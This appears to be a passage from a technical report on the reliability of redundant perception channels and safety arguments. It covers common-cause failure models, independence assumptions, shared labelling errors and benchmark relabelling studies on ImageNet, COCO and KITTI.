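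| Testing | One given network misses the person | Both miss the person | Share of one network's failures that the other has too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.04 | 20% |
| One shared suite | 0.10 | 0.02 | 20% |
| Two separate suites | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10% |
| One shared suite, twice as long | 0.05 | 0.01 | 20% |

Debugging both channels on a shared test suite halves both individual and coincident failures, so β does not change. Using separate suites also halves individual failures but cuts coincident failures to a quarter.

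The models differ more in what they leave out. Popov and Littlewood model single inputs, which Bishop points out makes it hard to represent a fault that affects many inputs at once. Bishop's β gives the same weight to a fault that causes one failure in a million as to one that causes a thousand. It also depends on the order in which testing finds faults. If testing removes rare mistakes first and leaves the ones that most developers make, β rises towards the largest s(i), so the remaining faults are more likely to be common ones.

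There is little evidence on whether faults common to several programs are more likely to survive debugging. Knight and Leveson suggested that they may be, and found that about half of the 45 faults in their programs involved two or more programs. In a preliminary review of the same data, Bishop found little correlation between how often a fault caused failures and how many programs contained it. But Bishop identified common faults by their similar failure rates, which put 35 of the 45 in only one program each. Knight and Leveson describe a mistake that caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, which Bishop's method would have counted as two separate faults.

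### The limit on what a second channel can add

To connect β with reliability, Bishop assumes that common and unique faults cause failures at similar rates and that unique faults cause failures independently. If each channel fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is

βp + (1 − β)²p².

Dividing p by this gives the improvement over a single channel, 1 / (β + (1 − β)²p). Suppose β is 1 percent. If each channel fails on one input in ten, the pair is about 9 times as reliable as one channel, close to the 10 times that independence would give. If each fails on one in a thousand, the improvement is about 91 times instead of 1,000. The improvement cannot exceed 1/β, or 100 times, however good the channels become, because almost all the remaining coincident failures come from common faults.

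Bishop cites some support for this plateau from experiments with a large population of programming-contest programs, in which the average improvement levelled off at around 100. In this model, debugging both channels on a common suite improves each channel without raising the limit, while using different test strategies raises it by reducing β. For the camera and lidar networks, which share three quarters of their failures, the limit is only 1.33.

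The plateau describes an average over many possible pairs, so it can't justify confidence in a particular pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, report that research has found no simple upper bound on the correlation between two channels' failures. They conclude that an assessor has to evaluate the pair as a whole.

The benefit of a different strategy depends on how different it is. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) studied this for single programs in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. They used data from 27 students who checked code and 36 who ran tests to find faults in two simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight deliberately inserted faults. Fifteen percent of the checkers missed one of these faults, while 94 percent of the testers missed the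 same fault.

Littlewood and colleagues used the students' results to estimate what percentage of faults would escape two rounds of fault-finding. In one program, 25.3 percent would escape two rounds of checking and 32.9 percent two rounds of testing, but only 17.9 percent would escape one round of each. In the other program, the corresponding figures were 23.5, 28.2 and 19.9 percent. Repeating a method brings diminishing returns because the faults that escape the first round tend to be ones the method is bad at finding. A second recording campaign on the same route through the yard would probably have the same limitation, even if every scene were new.

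### Retraining a network is not the same as fixing a fault

When a programmer corrects a wrong formula, the program's output changes only on inputs that depend on the formula. When developers find that a network misses people in rain, they usually add rainy scenes to the training data and retrain it. The network may then also detect people in snow, which the test never included, or it may improve only on scenes very similar to the new ones. Retraining also changes weights throughout the network, so the network may start to fail on dry scenes it used to get right.

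The formula for a shared suite still applies, because it does not require perfect repairs, only that the two channels fail independently on x for a given suite. ξ(x, t) can include failures that retraining has introduced. The failures may not be independent, however, if the networks also share other training data. Results that depend on testing never making a channel worse no longer hold in general, so an untested pair does not give a reliable upper bound on coincident failure, and a longer shared suite could be worse than two short ones. Bishop's model is harder to apply, because a network has no list of separate faults that developers could remove one at a time.

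*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) examines how further training affects a pair of components. In a driving simulator, a neural network drove a car while a separate monitor used lidar to detect obstacles and could trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and ran each saved version through the same scenarios. They then replayed the runs with the monitor active to see which crashes it would have prevented.

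One study found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could even make the network safer on its own but the car as a whole less safe. This can happen when the network learns to avoid the hazards that the monitor would have caught, leaving a larger share that the monitor cannot handle. The study used a simple simulated car and a network at an early stage of training, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. Because the monitor can become less effective without being changed, a team that retrains only one channel can't assume that earlier test results for the other, or for the pair, still apply.

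## What does a shared reference do to a combined failure-rate claim?

Developers want to multiply channel failure rates because testing the whole system directly is usually too expensive, but this is valid only if the channels fail independently. A shared reference can make them fail together and also prevent the tests from revealing those joint failures.

### How multiplication saves test cases

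Gottschalk and colleagues derive the size of a test from the chance that a bad system passes it by luck. If a system fails in a share T of cases, the probability that it gets through N independent cases without a failure is (1 − T)^N, or about e^(−TN). To keep this probability at or below α, the team needs

N ≥ −ln(α) / T.

At 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so a target of one failure in a million takes about three million failure-free cases.

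If two channels fail independently, each needs a failure rate of only √T, or one in a thousand. The team is making two claims, either of which could be wrong, so it allows each a 2.5 percent chance of error instead of 5. Each channel therefore needs −ln(0.025) / 0.001, or about 3,700 cases. Even with separate data for each channel, the total is about 7,400 cases, roughly 400 times fewer than the direct test needs.

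The saving in labelled data grows as the target gets stricter. For automated driving, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent channels would reduce their lowest estimate of the labelled frames needed from 1.5 trillion to about 52 million, and three channels would reduce it to about 1.5 million.

A weak correlation removes much of this benefit. If each channel fails at a small rate p and their failures have a correlation of ρ, both fail at a rate of about

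ρp + p².

If two channels each fail with probability p = 0.001 and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, the joint failure rate is 11 in a million, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Gottschalk and colleagues measured between their most diverse networks, the joint rate is about 600 in a million. In their driving example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the number of frames required from 52 million to 37 billion.

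### A reference error in one case out of 10,000

Suppose one in every 10,000 cases in the freight yard shows a person sitting on the ground, whom the labels omit and both networks have learned to ignore. Each network completes its 3,700 acceptance cases with no recorded failure, and the company claims a joint failure rate of at most one in a million. But both networks miss a person in at least one in every 10,000 cases, which is 100 times the claimed rate.

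The claim about each separate channel may still be nearly right, because the test indicates that recorded failures are rarer than one in 1,000 and hidden failures add only one in 10,000. The serious mistake is multiplying the two channels' failure rates, which treats a failure they always share as a rare coincidence, although it adds its full rate to the joint total.

Correct labels would not have reliably exposed the problem in such a short test. On average, 3,700 cases contain 0.37 scenes of this kind, so a network that misses every such scene would still pass 69 percent of the time. The company was relying on independence to rule out failures too rare to be found in a test of that size.

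Testing the pair directly on three million cases would remove the need to assume independence. Those cases would include about 300 people sitting on the ground. The pair would fail the test if the labels were correct, but with the company's labels it would pass with no recorded failures.

### Models that include a correlation

Engineers who validate vehicle sensors know that independence is doubtful, and some include dependence in their calculations. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) uses a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of an error varies from moment to moment. For example, a burst of rain makes errors more likely in every sensor. Given the error probability at a particular moment, the sensors err independently. This probability follows a beta distribution with mean p. For two sensors,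 the joint rate is the same as above, about ρp + p². The ρp term is the variance of the error probability, so this is Eckhardt and Lee's result with a particular distribution of difficulty.

Berk and colleagues apply the model to three identical sensors with majority voting, so the system fails when at least two sensors err. Each sensor makes one dangerous error in ten million hours. If the errors are independent, the system's error rate is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ per hour. With a correlation of 0.00001, it is about seven million times higher. (For such weak correlations they switch to a related model, because the beta-binomial becomes hard to compute.)

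Berk and colleagues also calculate how long each sensor must run without an error to support a system target of one error in ten million hours. Each sensor needs 40 hours if the sensors are independent, up to 5,900 hours if the correlation is at most 0.0001, and 19.2 million hours if they always err together. The correlation therefore matters far more than any improvement in the sensors, but Berk and colleagues assumed its values instead of measuring them. They acknowledge that the problem then becomes demonstrating a low correlation, which will probably take more testing.

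In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on validating perception in automated vehicles, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) apply the same approach to a target of one error in a billion hours. With independent sensors and two-out-of-three voting, about 1,000 hours of testing per sensor would be enough, whereas testing the whole system would take about two billion. They expect radar, cameras and lidar to have only weakly dependent errors because the sensors work on different physical principles. This is reasonable for errors caused by rain or glare, but different physics does not protect against errors caused by a shared labelling guideline. For road tests, they say ground truth comes from high-performance reference sensors and partly from manual labelling, but they also propose a method that needs no ground truth.

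The beta-binomial model can't represent some extreme kinds of dependence, and an error that every channel has learned from the same labels may be one of them. Suppose three channels each fail in one case out of 1,000, and in one case out of 10,000 all three fail because of a shared reference error. The true failures of any two channels then have a correlation of about 0.1. A beta-binomial model with this correlation gives the right joint failure rate for each pair, but it predicts that all three will fail together in only about 0.18 cases per 10,000. The true rate is at least one per 10,000, more than five times higher. A team that estimated the correlation from recorded failures could get a value close to zero, and would then underestimate the rate much more.

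Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations between networks, all against one set of labels. On images of handwritten letters, training two networks on separate halves of the data lowered the correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58, while changing the architecture or starting weights made almost no difference. The halves came from a single labelled dataset, so both networks could still learn any systematic labelling error in it.

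Wrong labels can also make a measured correlation too high. If both networks correctly classify a mislabeled image, the scoring software records a failure for each. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. In the more certain half, the correlation between recorded errors was at least 0.98, even for networks with separate data, architectures and starting weights. Incorrect labels would produce this pattern, but so would ambiguous handwriting.

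Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, review ways to reduce road testing for assisted and automated driving. An annex to the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448 allows one of these, which is to set a separate test target for each redundant channel. They warn that this is valid only if the channels share no failure modes, such as identical functional deficiencies, or if the statistical model accounts for the dependence. For the second case, they refer to the models used by Berk and colleagues.

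They discuss redundancy without estimating the correlation or mentioning errors in the reference. They also conclude that the approach has no major missing links, which seems generous because Berk and colleagues left open how to show that the correlation is low. More usefully, they recommend that whoever applies the approach should fully understand the system's internal structure, because a simplified description may hide dependencies. For learned channels, this would have to include the training data and labelling guideline, since inspecting the software would not show that two networks had learned the same convention.

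### A test of independence for driverless freight trains

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, go further by proposing a statistical test of independence. Their design is for slow freight trains with no staff on board. It has three modules with two camera channels each, one using a neural network and the other preferably using conventional image processing. Within a module, either channel can report an obstacle. The train brakes if the three modules disagree, so the system misses an obstacle only if all three modules miss it.

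In the example, each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles. Multiplying the miss rates gives 0.16 percent for a two-channel module and about four in a billion for all three modules. With two obstacles or episodes of degraded images a day, the result is 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, well below the tolerable rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

To justify multiplying the channels' failure rates within a module, Gleirscher and colleagues would run the same images through both channels. For each image, an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of pixels are statistically independent. If they are, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently. If they are not, the developers retrain or redesign the neural network.

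This conclusion does not follow, because two channels can use different parts of an image and still both miss a person lying between the rails. The test could also reject a good pair, since two channels that correctly detect a cow on the track should both rely on the pixels that show the cow. Wrong labels can't directly distort the test's result, because it doesn't use labels. But it doesn't count errors either, so it can't estimate how often the channels fail together. The paper describes the procedure but reports no results from it. The 4 percent is an assumption informed by published error rates.

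A small shared error would invalidate the calculation. At two demands a day, the system exceeds the tolerable rate if all six channels miss the same obstacle in more than about 1.2 in a million demands. If a shared reference error caused all six to miss it in one in 10,000 demands, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 83 times the tolerable rate.

The conventional channels make this less likely, because they do not learn from labels. But their developers still need example images to tune and test them, and Gleirscher and colleagues test both kinds of channel with images from a database of obstacles on tracks. They draw images at random until they have covered every known class of obstacle, and use the number of draws to judge whether an undetected class might remain. This can reveal a class that is rare in the database, but no number of draws will produce a class that the database's builders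 did not regard as an obstacle.

Gleirscher and colleagues also note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. The standard therefore does not accept it as protection against errors learned from data, because those errors are systematic.

### Two arguments with the same assumption

A safety case can also use redundant arguments. In a multi-legged argument, two or more separate lines of reasoning, called legs, support the same claim. The case for the Sizewell B protection software had one leg about the quality of the development process and another about direct evaluation of the finished system. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, ask how much confidence a second leg adds.

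They start with a single leg. A system that handles 4,603 demands without failure gives 99 percent confidence that its failure probability is below one in a thousand, provided that the assumptions behind the test are true. Let a be the doubt that remains when they are true, here 1 percent, and d the probability that they are false. If the assessor cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, the total doubt is at most

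a(1 − d) + d.

With *d* at 1 percent, the total doubt is about 2 percent, twice as much as before. A longer test reduces *a* but not *d*, so ten times as many failure-free demands would make *a* negligible but still leave 1 percent doubt. If one of the assumptions is that the labels are correct, more tests with the same labels cannot reduce the doubt about that assumption.

A second leg can help if its assumptions are different. Bloomfield and Littlewood call two legs independent if, for example, each gives 90 percent confidence by itself and both together give 99 percent. They think real arguments will rarely be independent in this way. Suppose each leg has 10 percent doubt, and 8 of those points come from a labelling guideline that both legs rely on. Even if the legs are otherwise independent, the second leg can reduce only the remaining 2 points, so together they give about 92 percent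 confidence instead of 99.

In the freight yard, the second leg might be a new test that a separate department runs using the same guideline. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention arguments in which teams of analysts who do not communicate build separate legs from exactly the same evidence. This can catch an analyst's mistake but not a mistake in the evidence. They also cite research which found that physicists overestimated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, for more than a century, despite having many independent groups. A better choice is a second leg designed to avoid a known weakness of the first, which in the yard would mean evidence that does not depend on the guideline.

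Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analyse an argument with two legs. One is a test that relies on an oracle, and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too. They model such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which uncertain facts affect which others, with a probability table for each. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg reduces the doubt to a third. Under other assumptions, a second leg that completely supports the claim lowers confidence in it. They take no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

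Shared labels could produce such a drop. Suppose an assessor is 95 percent sure that the guideline is sound and accepts the safety claim if it is. A further test with the same guideline then records no failures. If the guideline is sound, the assessor puts the probability of a perfect score at 40 percent, because even a good channel will sometimes fail. If the guideline is wrong, it has removed some of the hardest cases from the scoring, such as people on the ground, so the probability is higher, say 80 percent. By Bayes' rule, the perfect score lowers the assessor's confidence in the guideline from 95 to about 90 percent, and confidence in the safety claim falls with it.

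Researchers are still working on how to calculate confidence in a complete safety argument. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method based on how an argument divides its main claim into smaller ones. Any such calculation must count a shared assumption only once, however many parts of the argument rely on it.

### Can an allowance for common causes cover the labels?

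Engineers might reply that they can allow for shared causes without identifying every one, by including a factor β, as in Bishop's model, for the share of one channel's failures that the other also has. If each channel fails in one case out of 1,000 and β is 10 percent, the joint rate is about one in 10,000. This would cover the reference error in the freight yard, but the claim would be 100 times weaker than one that assumes independent failures.

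The allowance stops working if the company uses more testing to strengthen the claim. β is a proportion, so the allowance falls with each channel's recorded failure rate, but the reference error remains at one case in 10,000.

| Failure-free cases per channel | Claimed rate for each channel | Joint claim if independent | Joint claim with β = 10% | Actual joint rate with the reference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
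| 3,700 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| 37,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 100,000 | at least 1 in 10,000 |
| 370,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in a million | at least 1 in 10,000 |

The team should therefore allow for shared labels by adding a fixed rate to the combined failure rate it claims, and should not reduce that allowance after further tests with the same labels. Data for setting the allowance are hard to find.

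Acceptance results can't measure the dependence between channels, because the scoring software counts their shared errors as correct. Even with perfect labels, measuring it would take up the saving in test cases that comes from multiplying the channels' failure rates. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how many cases a team needs to show that the correlation is low enough for a given system target. For a target of one failure in a million at 95 percent confidence, their formula gives about 2.7 million cases, even if the true correlation is zero, compared with three million for testing the combined system directly.

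A team could also take β from earlier projects. This would help only if someone had scored the earlier channels against a better reference, and if the labels contained similar errors. Otherwise the old figure would leave out the same kind of failure as the new test.

Checking a sample of labels against a more accurate reference estimates how often the labels are wrong, which is an upper limit on how often the channels can share a reference error. By the formula for failure-free tests, finding no errors in 30,000 labels shows, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. To support a limit of one in a million, the team would have to check three million labels and find no errors. If it checked all 7,400 acceptance cases and found no errors, it could claim only that fewer than about four labels in 10,000 were wrong. The joint failure claim could then be no lower than about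 four in 10,000, only 2.5 times lower than the claim for a single channel.

The limit is cautious because the channels may not learn every error in the labels. A team that wants to claim less dependence needs evidence of which errors the channels learn. Without that evidence, the allowance depends on expert judgement, and the probability that the judgement is wrong should be included in d, the part of the doubt that further failure-free tests can't reduce.

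## How often do trained models and test labels contain the same errors?

Most of the evidence comes from public image benchmarks, because anyone can relabel the test images and rescore published models. Relabelling shows how many labels are wrong, and rescoring shows whether correcting them changes which model scores best. The number of failures a shared reference hides depends instead on how often a model gives the same wrong answer as the label. Few studies report that rate, although some publish enough figures to calculate it.

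### Counting wrong labels

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged items for which a trained model favoured a different label. Five paid online workers then reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. An item counted as mislabelled if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. On average across the test sets, at least 3.3 percent of labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for quick sketches.

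The best known of the ten is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers use its 50,000 validation images as a test set, and each image has a single label. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6 percent of the images. Experts then checked a sample of images that the program had not flagged and found faults in 16 percent, which raises the estimate for the whole set to about 20 percent. More than half of the faulty images in this sample showed several objects but had only one label.

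The program had therefore missed more than two-thirds of the faulty labels. It looked for labels that differed from a model's prediction, but a model that has learned an error predicts the same wrong label. Such audits take little effort, but they are least likely to find the errors that matter most for redundant channels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole validation set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They estimated that about 12 percent of the labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 percent of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Their figure is lower than 20 percent mainly because they accept the old label if it names any object in the picture. Any label error rate depends on what counts as a wrong label.

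### Rankings before and after correction

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting the labels they knew to be wrong, and the overall ranking hardly changed. They then looked only at the 1,428 images for which most reviewers agreed on a different label. When the corrected labels replaced the original, wrong ones for these images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to first.

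NASNet ranked first because it reproduced those wrong labels more often than any of the other 33 models. But the way the images were chosen exaggerates the reversal. The program that flagged them used ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, so an image usually entered this subset because ResNet-50 predicted a different label and the reviewers agreed with that label. This gave models that resemble ResNet-50 an advantage under the corrected labels, and ResNet-50 itself rose to second.

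Northcutt and colleagues also did not determine the cause. The larger networks may have learned wrong labels in the training set, or their developers may have tuned them on wrong labels in the validation set. Either would be a serious problem for redundant channels, but cleaning the training labels would not fix the effects of tuning on wrong validation labels.

### Models that learn the labeller's choice

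ImageNet's labels came mainly from search engines. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, explain that ImageNet's creators searched the web for each class name and then asked workers whether each picture contained that class. The workers did not see the other classes, so they had no reason to reject a label when another fit better. If a picture showed a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, its label depended on which search had found it.

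When a picture shows several objects but its label names only one, a model that recognised them all would still have to guess which one the label named. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, used this to test whether models had learned the biases of the labelling process. They collected new labels that could name several objects per image, then calculated how often a model would match the old label if it picked one of the correct answers at random. For pictures labelled "desktop computer", it would match 29.9 percent of the time, whereas two of the best models matched 71.1 percent of the time.

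Models may agree with labels partly because both tend to name the most prominent object, but this does not seem to explain all of the agreement. Tsipras and colleagues tested this on 10,000 images, of which 2,156 showed objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the label. Models still predicted the label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, when a soldier wore a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, people tended to call the picture "military uniform", while models predicted the label, "pickelhaube".

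This shows that a network can learn an unwritten labelling convention from examples, including parts that people looking at the same pictures do not follow. It is not yet evidence of shared errors, because many of these labels describe the picture correctly.

Models can also score higher by learning the labelling convention, which looks like progress. Among the less accurate half of the models that Beyer and colleagues tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels corresponded to an extra 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

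To save work, however, they kept the old label without review whenever all the models they used to propose labels agreed with it. This left about 25,000 of the 50,000 images unchecked. Most of those labels are probably right, but any error that the old label shared with every model stayed in the corrected set.

### How many wrong labels does a model repeat?

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) provide the figures closest to the rate at which models and test labels share errors. They relabelled all 31,250 validation images in 625 of the ImageNet classes. The classes they left out were mainly animal species that only specialists can tell apart. For 2,972 images, the old label matched none of the new labels. Another 1,345 images showed nothing from any class, and they accepted any answer for those.

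For each of 13 models, the paper reports the share of images the model got right under the old labels and the share it got right under both the old and new labels. The difference is the share on which the model matched an old label that the new annotators rejected. Converting this share to a number of images and dividing by the 2,972 wrong labels gives the proportion of those labels that the model repeated.

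| Model | How it chooses a class | Accuracy on new labels | Wrong old labels repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 90.0% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 88.9% | 58% |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | Trained on ImageNet labels | 86.5% | 55% |
| DINOv3, nearest-neighbour version | Uses the labels of similar ImageNet training images | 85.6% | 54% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | Matches the image to class names | 87.1% | 48% |
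| DINOv3, text-guided version | Matches the image to class names | 85.0% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | General-purpose language model that accepts images | 82.4% | 38% |

EVA-02 had the highest accuracy under both sets of labels, and its score barely changed, from 90.1 percent with the old labels to 90.0 percent with the new ones. But of the roughly 3,110 images it got wrong by the new labels, 1,800 (58 percent) were counted as correct under the old ones. The score stayed nearly the same because almost as many answers that are correct by the new labels were counted as wrong under the old ones. For GPT-4o, only about 20 percent of the errors were counted as correct under the old labels, but those labels understated its accuracy by six points.

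A model may repeat a wrong test label because it learned the mistake from training labels, or because the picture misleads people and models alike. A suspension bridge photographed from below, for example, may look like a pier to both. The two versions of DINOv3 help separate these explanations. They have almost the same accuracy on the new labels, but the version that relies on ImageNet's training labels repeated 54 percent of the wrong test labels, while the other repeated 44 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the first version also uses a much larger network. Still, it suggests that most of the overlap comes from something other than ImageNet's training labels, and that using those labels adds to it.

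If so, training two channels on labels from separate sources would reduce their shared errors less than one might hope. GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 do not classify by ImageNet's training labels, yet each repeated well over a third of the wrong labels.

The table also allows a rough estimate of how many wrong labels two models share. EVA-02 repeated about 1,800 of the 2,972 wrong labels and EfficientNet-L2 about 1,710. Even with the least possible overlap, both must have repeated the same wrong label on about 540 images. If the two networks were redundant channels, testing against the old labels would miss a joint failure rate of at least 1.7 percent. Back-to-back testing would miss these failures too. The real overlap is probably larger, since even if the two repeated wrong labels independently, they would coincide on about 1,040 images.

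These counts depend on the new labels being right. The annotation tool showed annotators a model's top 20 predictions, which may have influenced them. In a follow-up on difficult images where GPT-4o disagreed with the new labels, annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time. Some of the 2,972 "wrong" labels may therefore be correct, and models that repeated them would then be correct too. But the table would omit any mistake shared by the old labels, the new labels and the models.

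Volkov and colleagues later found the same pattern on all 50,000 images. Correcting the labels raised EVA-02's score by 0.05 points and GPT-5.4's by 5.1. Volkov and colleagues also estimated that errors are more common in six newer test sets that use ImageNet's classes with different images.

### Outlines and missing objects in COCO

COCO is a standard set of everyday photographs for object detection, where a model finds each object and marks its position. The usual score, average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many of the labelled objects a detector finds with how many false detections it makes.

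Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, had annotators redo all 123,287 training and validation images under stricter instructions for tracing outlines. They then trained the same type of detector on each set of labels and tested both versions on both sets. The scores for tracing objects were:

| Trained on | Tested on the original labels | Tested on the new labels |
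|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| New labels | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Each version scored more than two points higher than the other when the test used the same annotation style as its training. The photographs and the type of network were the same in every case, so the choice of reference labels determined which version scored higher. Zimmermann and colleagues consider neither set of labels better than the other. A team with only one set of labels can't tell how much of a score comes from matching the annotation style.

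*Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) describes an error that appears both in COCO's labels and in the output of detectors trained on them. COCO's original annotators used a tool that could not cut a hole in an outline, so they filled in the handles of scissors, and the detectors learned to do the same. A filled handle was correct under the original test labels. Singh and colleagues refined the outlines with the help of a segmentation model, checked every outline in the validation set by hand and rescored the detectors. For four strong detectors, average scores rose in 69 of 80 categories and fell in 11, including scissors, bowls and dining tables. The researchers inspected the outputs and found that the detectors often filled in the holes in scissors and included objects standing on a table as part of the table.

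All fifty detectors in the study scored higher on the refined outlines, but many pairs swapped ranks. A family of detectors that draws sharper outlines gained the most. In one pair that swapped, people could easily see that the detector ranked lower by the original labels drew more accurate shapes. A model helped to draw the refined outlines, so the new scores may also favour detectors that draw as that model does.

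Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, looked for objects missing from the labels. At least 11 people judged each object. Annotators increased the number of labelled objects in COCO's validation images by 40 percent, mostly by adding small, partly hidden or crowded ones. The scores of six detectors fell by up to about five points, but their ranking changed only slightly.

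The two results are compatible because sharper outlines help some detectors more than others, whereas most detectors miss many of the same small objects, so their scores fall together. A stable ranking is reassuring when choosing between detectors, but much less so when relying on one detector to catch what another has missed.

### Relabelling driving images

KITTI is a set of street scenes recorded from a car. Its creators labelled 7,481 images but left objects unlabelled in some areas, which they marked "don't care". When Penquitt and colleagues counted every visible object, including those in the marked areas, the total rose from 39,597 to 63,348.

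Much of that 60 percent increase reflects a stated rule, so it is not an error rate. The increase also depends heavily on object size. The original labels omitted 22,710 objects that most annotators recognised. The omissions that matter most for a vehicle about to move are the 961 objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators recognised with high confidence, equal to 2.4 percent of the original total.

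The effect on detectors was much larger in KITTI than in COCO. The first three detectors in this table had been trained further on KITTI's original labels, unlike Grounding DINO, which detects objects that match a written description.

| Detector | Score on original labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

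Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six detectors to first when scored on the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues think it improved because some of its correct detections had counted as false alarms under the original labels. When they trained RT-DETR on the new labels instead of the original ones, its score on the new labels rose by 34 points and its score on the original labels fell by 44.

Missing distant objects explain only part of this. For large objects alone, RT-DETR's score fell from 80 to 44, while Grounding DINO's rose from 36 to 68. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably also learned where its annotators drew the edges of boxes and how they divided similar classes, such as cars and vans. These habits may be harmless. A fall of 50 points shows how closely a detector can fit one set of labels and how much of a good score can depend on testing it against the same set, but it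 does not mean that the detector overlooks half the traffic.

An earlier paper by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), found that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or badly placed. Even the best of several automatic methods for finding these errors missed up to 66 percent of them. The methods rank the differences between a detector's output and the labels, so they cannot find a pedestrian that both the detector and the annotators overlooked.

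The corrected pedestrian labels also keep part of the original convention. Annotators answered whether each figure was a real human and, separately, what the person was doing. A figure received a high probability of "pedestrian" only if it was a real human who was standing, walking or running. This definition is reasonable because KITTI has a separate class for seated people. But if a company used only the pedestrian labels for its freight yard, a driver sitting on the ground to eat lunch would not count as a pedestrian, even though the labels had been carefully checked.

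Some studies estimate the harm from label errors by adding artificial ones. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured misplaced boxes in sequences from driving datasets including Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes. It then treated the original Argoverse labels as correct, added random errors of a similar size to the validation labels and rescored a detector. The detector never learned these added errors, so the experiment covers only errors that the detector and the labels do not share.

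Large collections of chest X-rays often have labels that software extracted from radiologists' written reports. If the software misreads a phrase such as "no change in the effusion" as meaning that there is no fluid around the lung, it can make the same mistake in the training and test sets. A network can then score well by learning which X-rays tend to come with that phrase. Radiologists would find the wrong labels by rereading the test images, but measuring the shared error also requires counting how many of those labels the network repeats.

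### When the reference is a model's output

Language models increasingly write reference answers or judge the answers of other models. Whether this hides errors depends on how often two models make the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues measured how often models make the same errors on two leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71, and on a task in which 20 models rated résumés. On the leaderboards, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered wrongly. If every question had four options and models guessed among the three wrong ones, they would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed 97 percent of the time. A model from Google and one from Writer agreed 99.9 percent of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying models from two suppliers therefore does not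 guarantee that they fail differently.

They also found that more accurate models tended to agree more when they were wrong. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the easily avoided mistakes that differ from model to model, so their remaining errors are on questions that mislead all of them. As models improve, a model used as a judge may make fewer errors but share more of them with the models it judges. The leaderboard experiment described earlier, in which a model's answers replaced the answer key, shows how such shared errors affect scores.

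Voting among models does not remove the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on questions about Colombian law and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 percent. A team that used the majority answer as its reference would have marked many of the best model's correct answers wrong.

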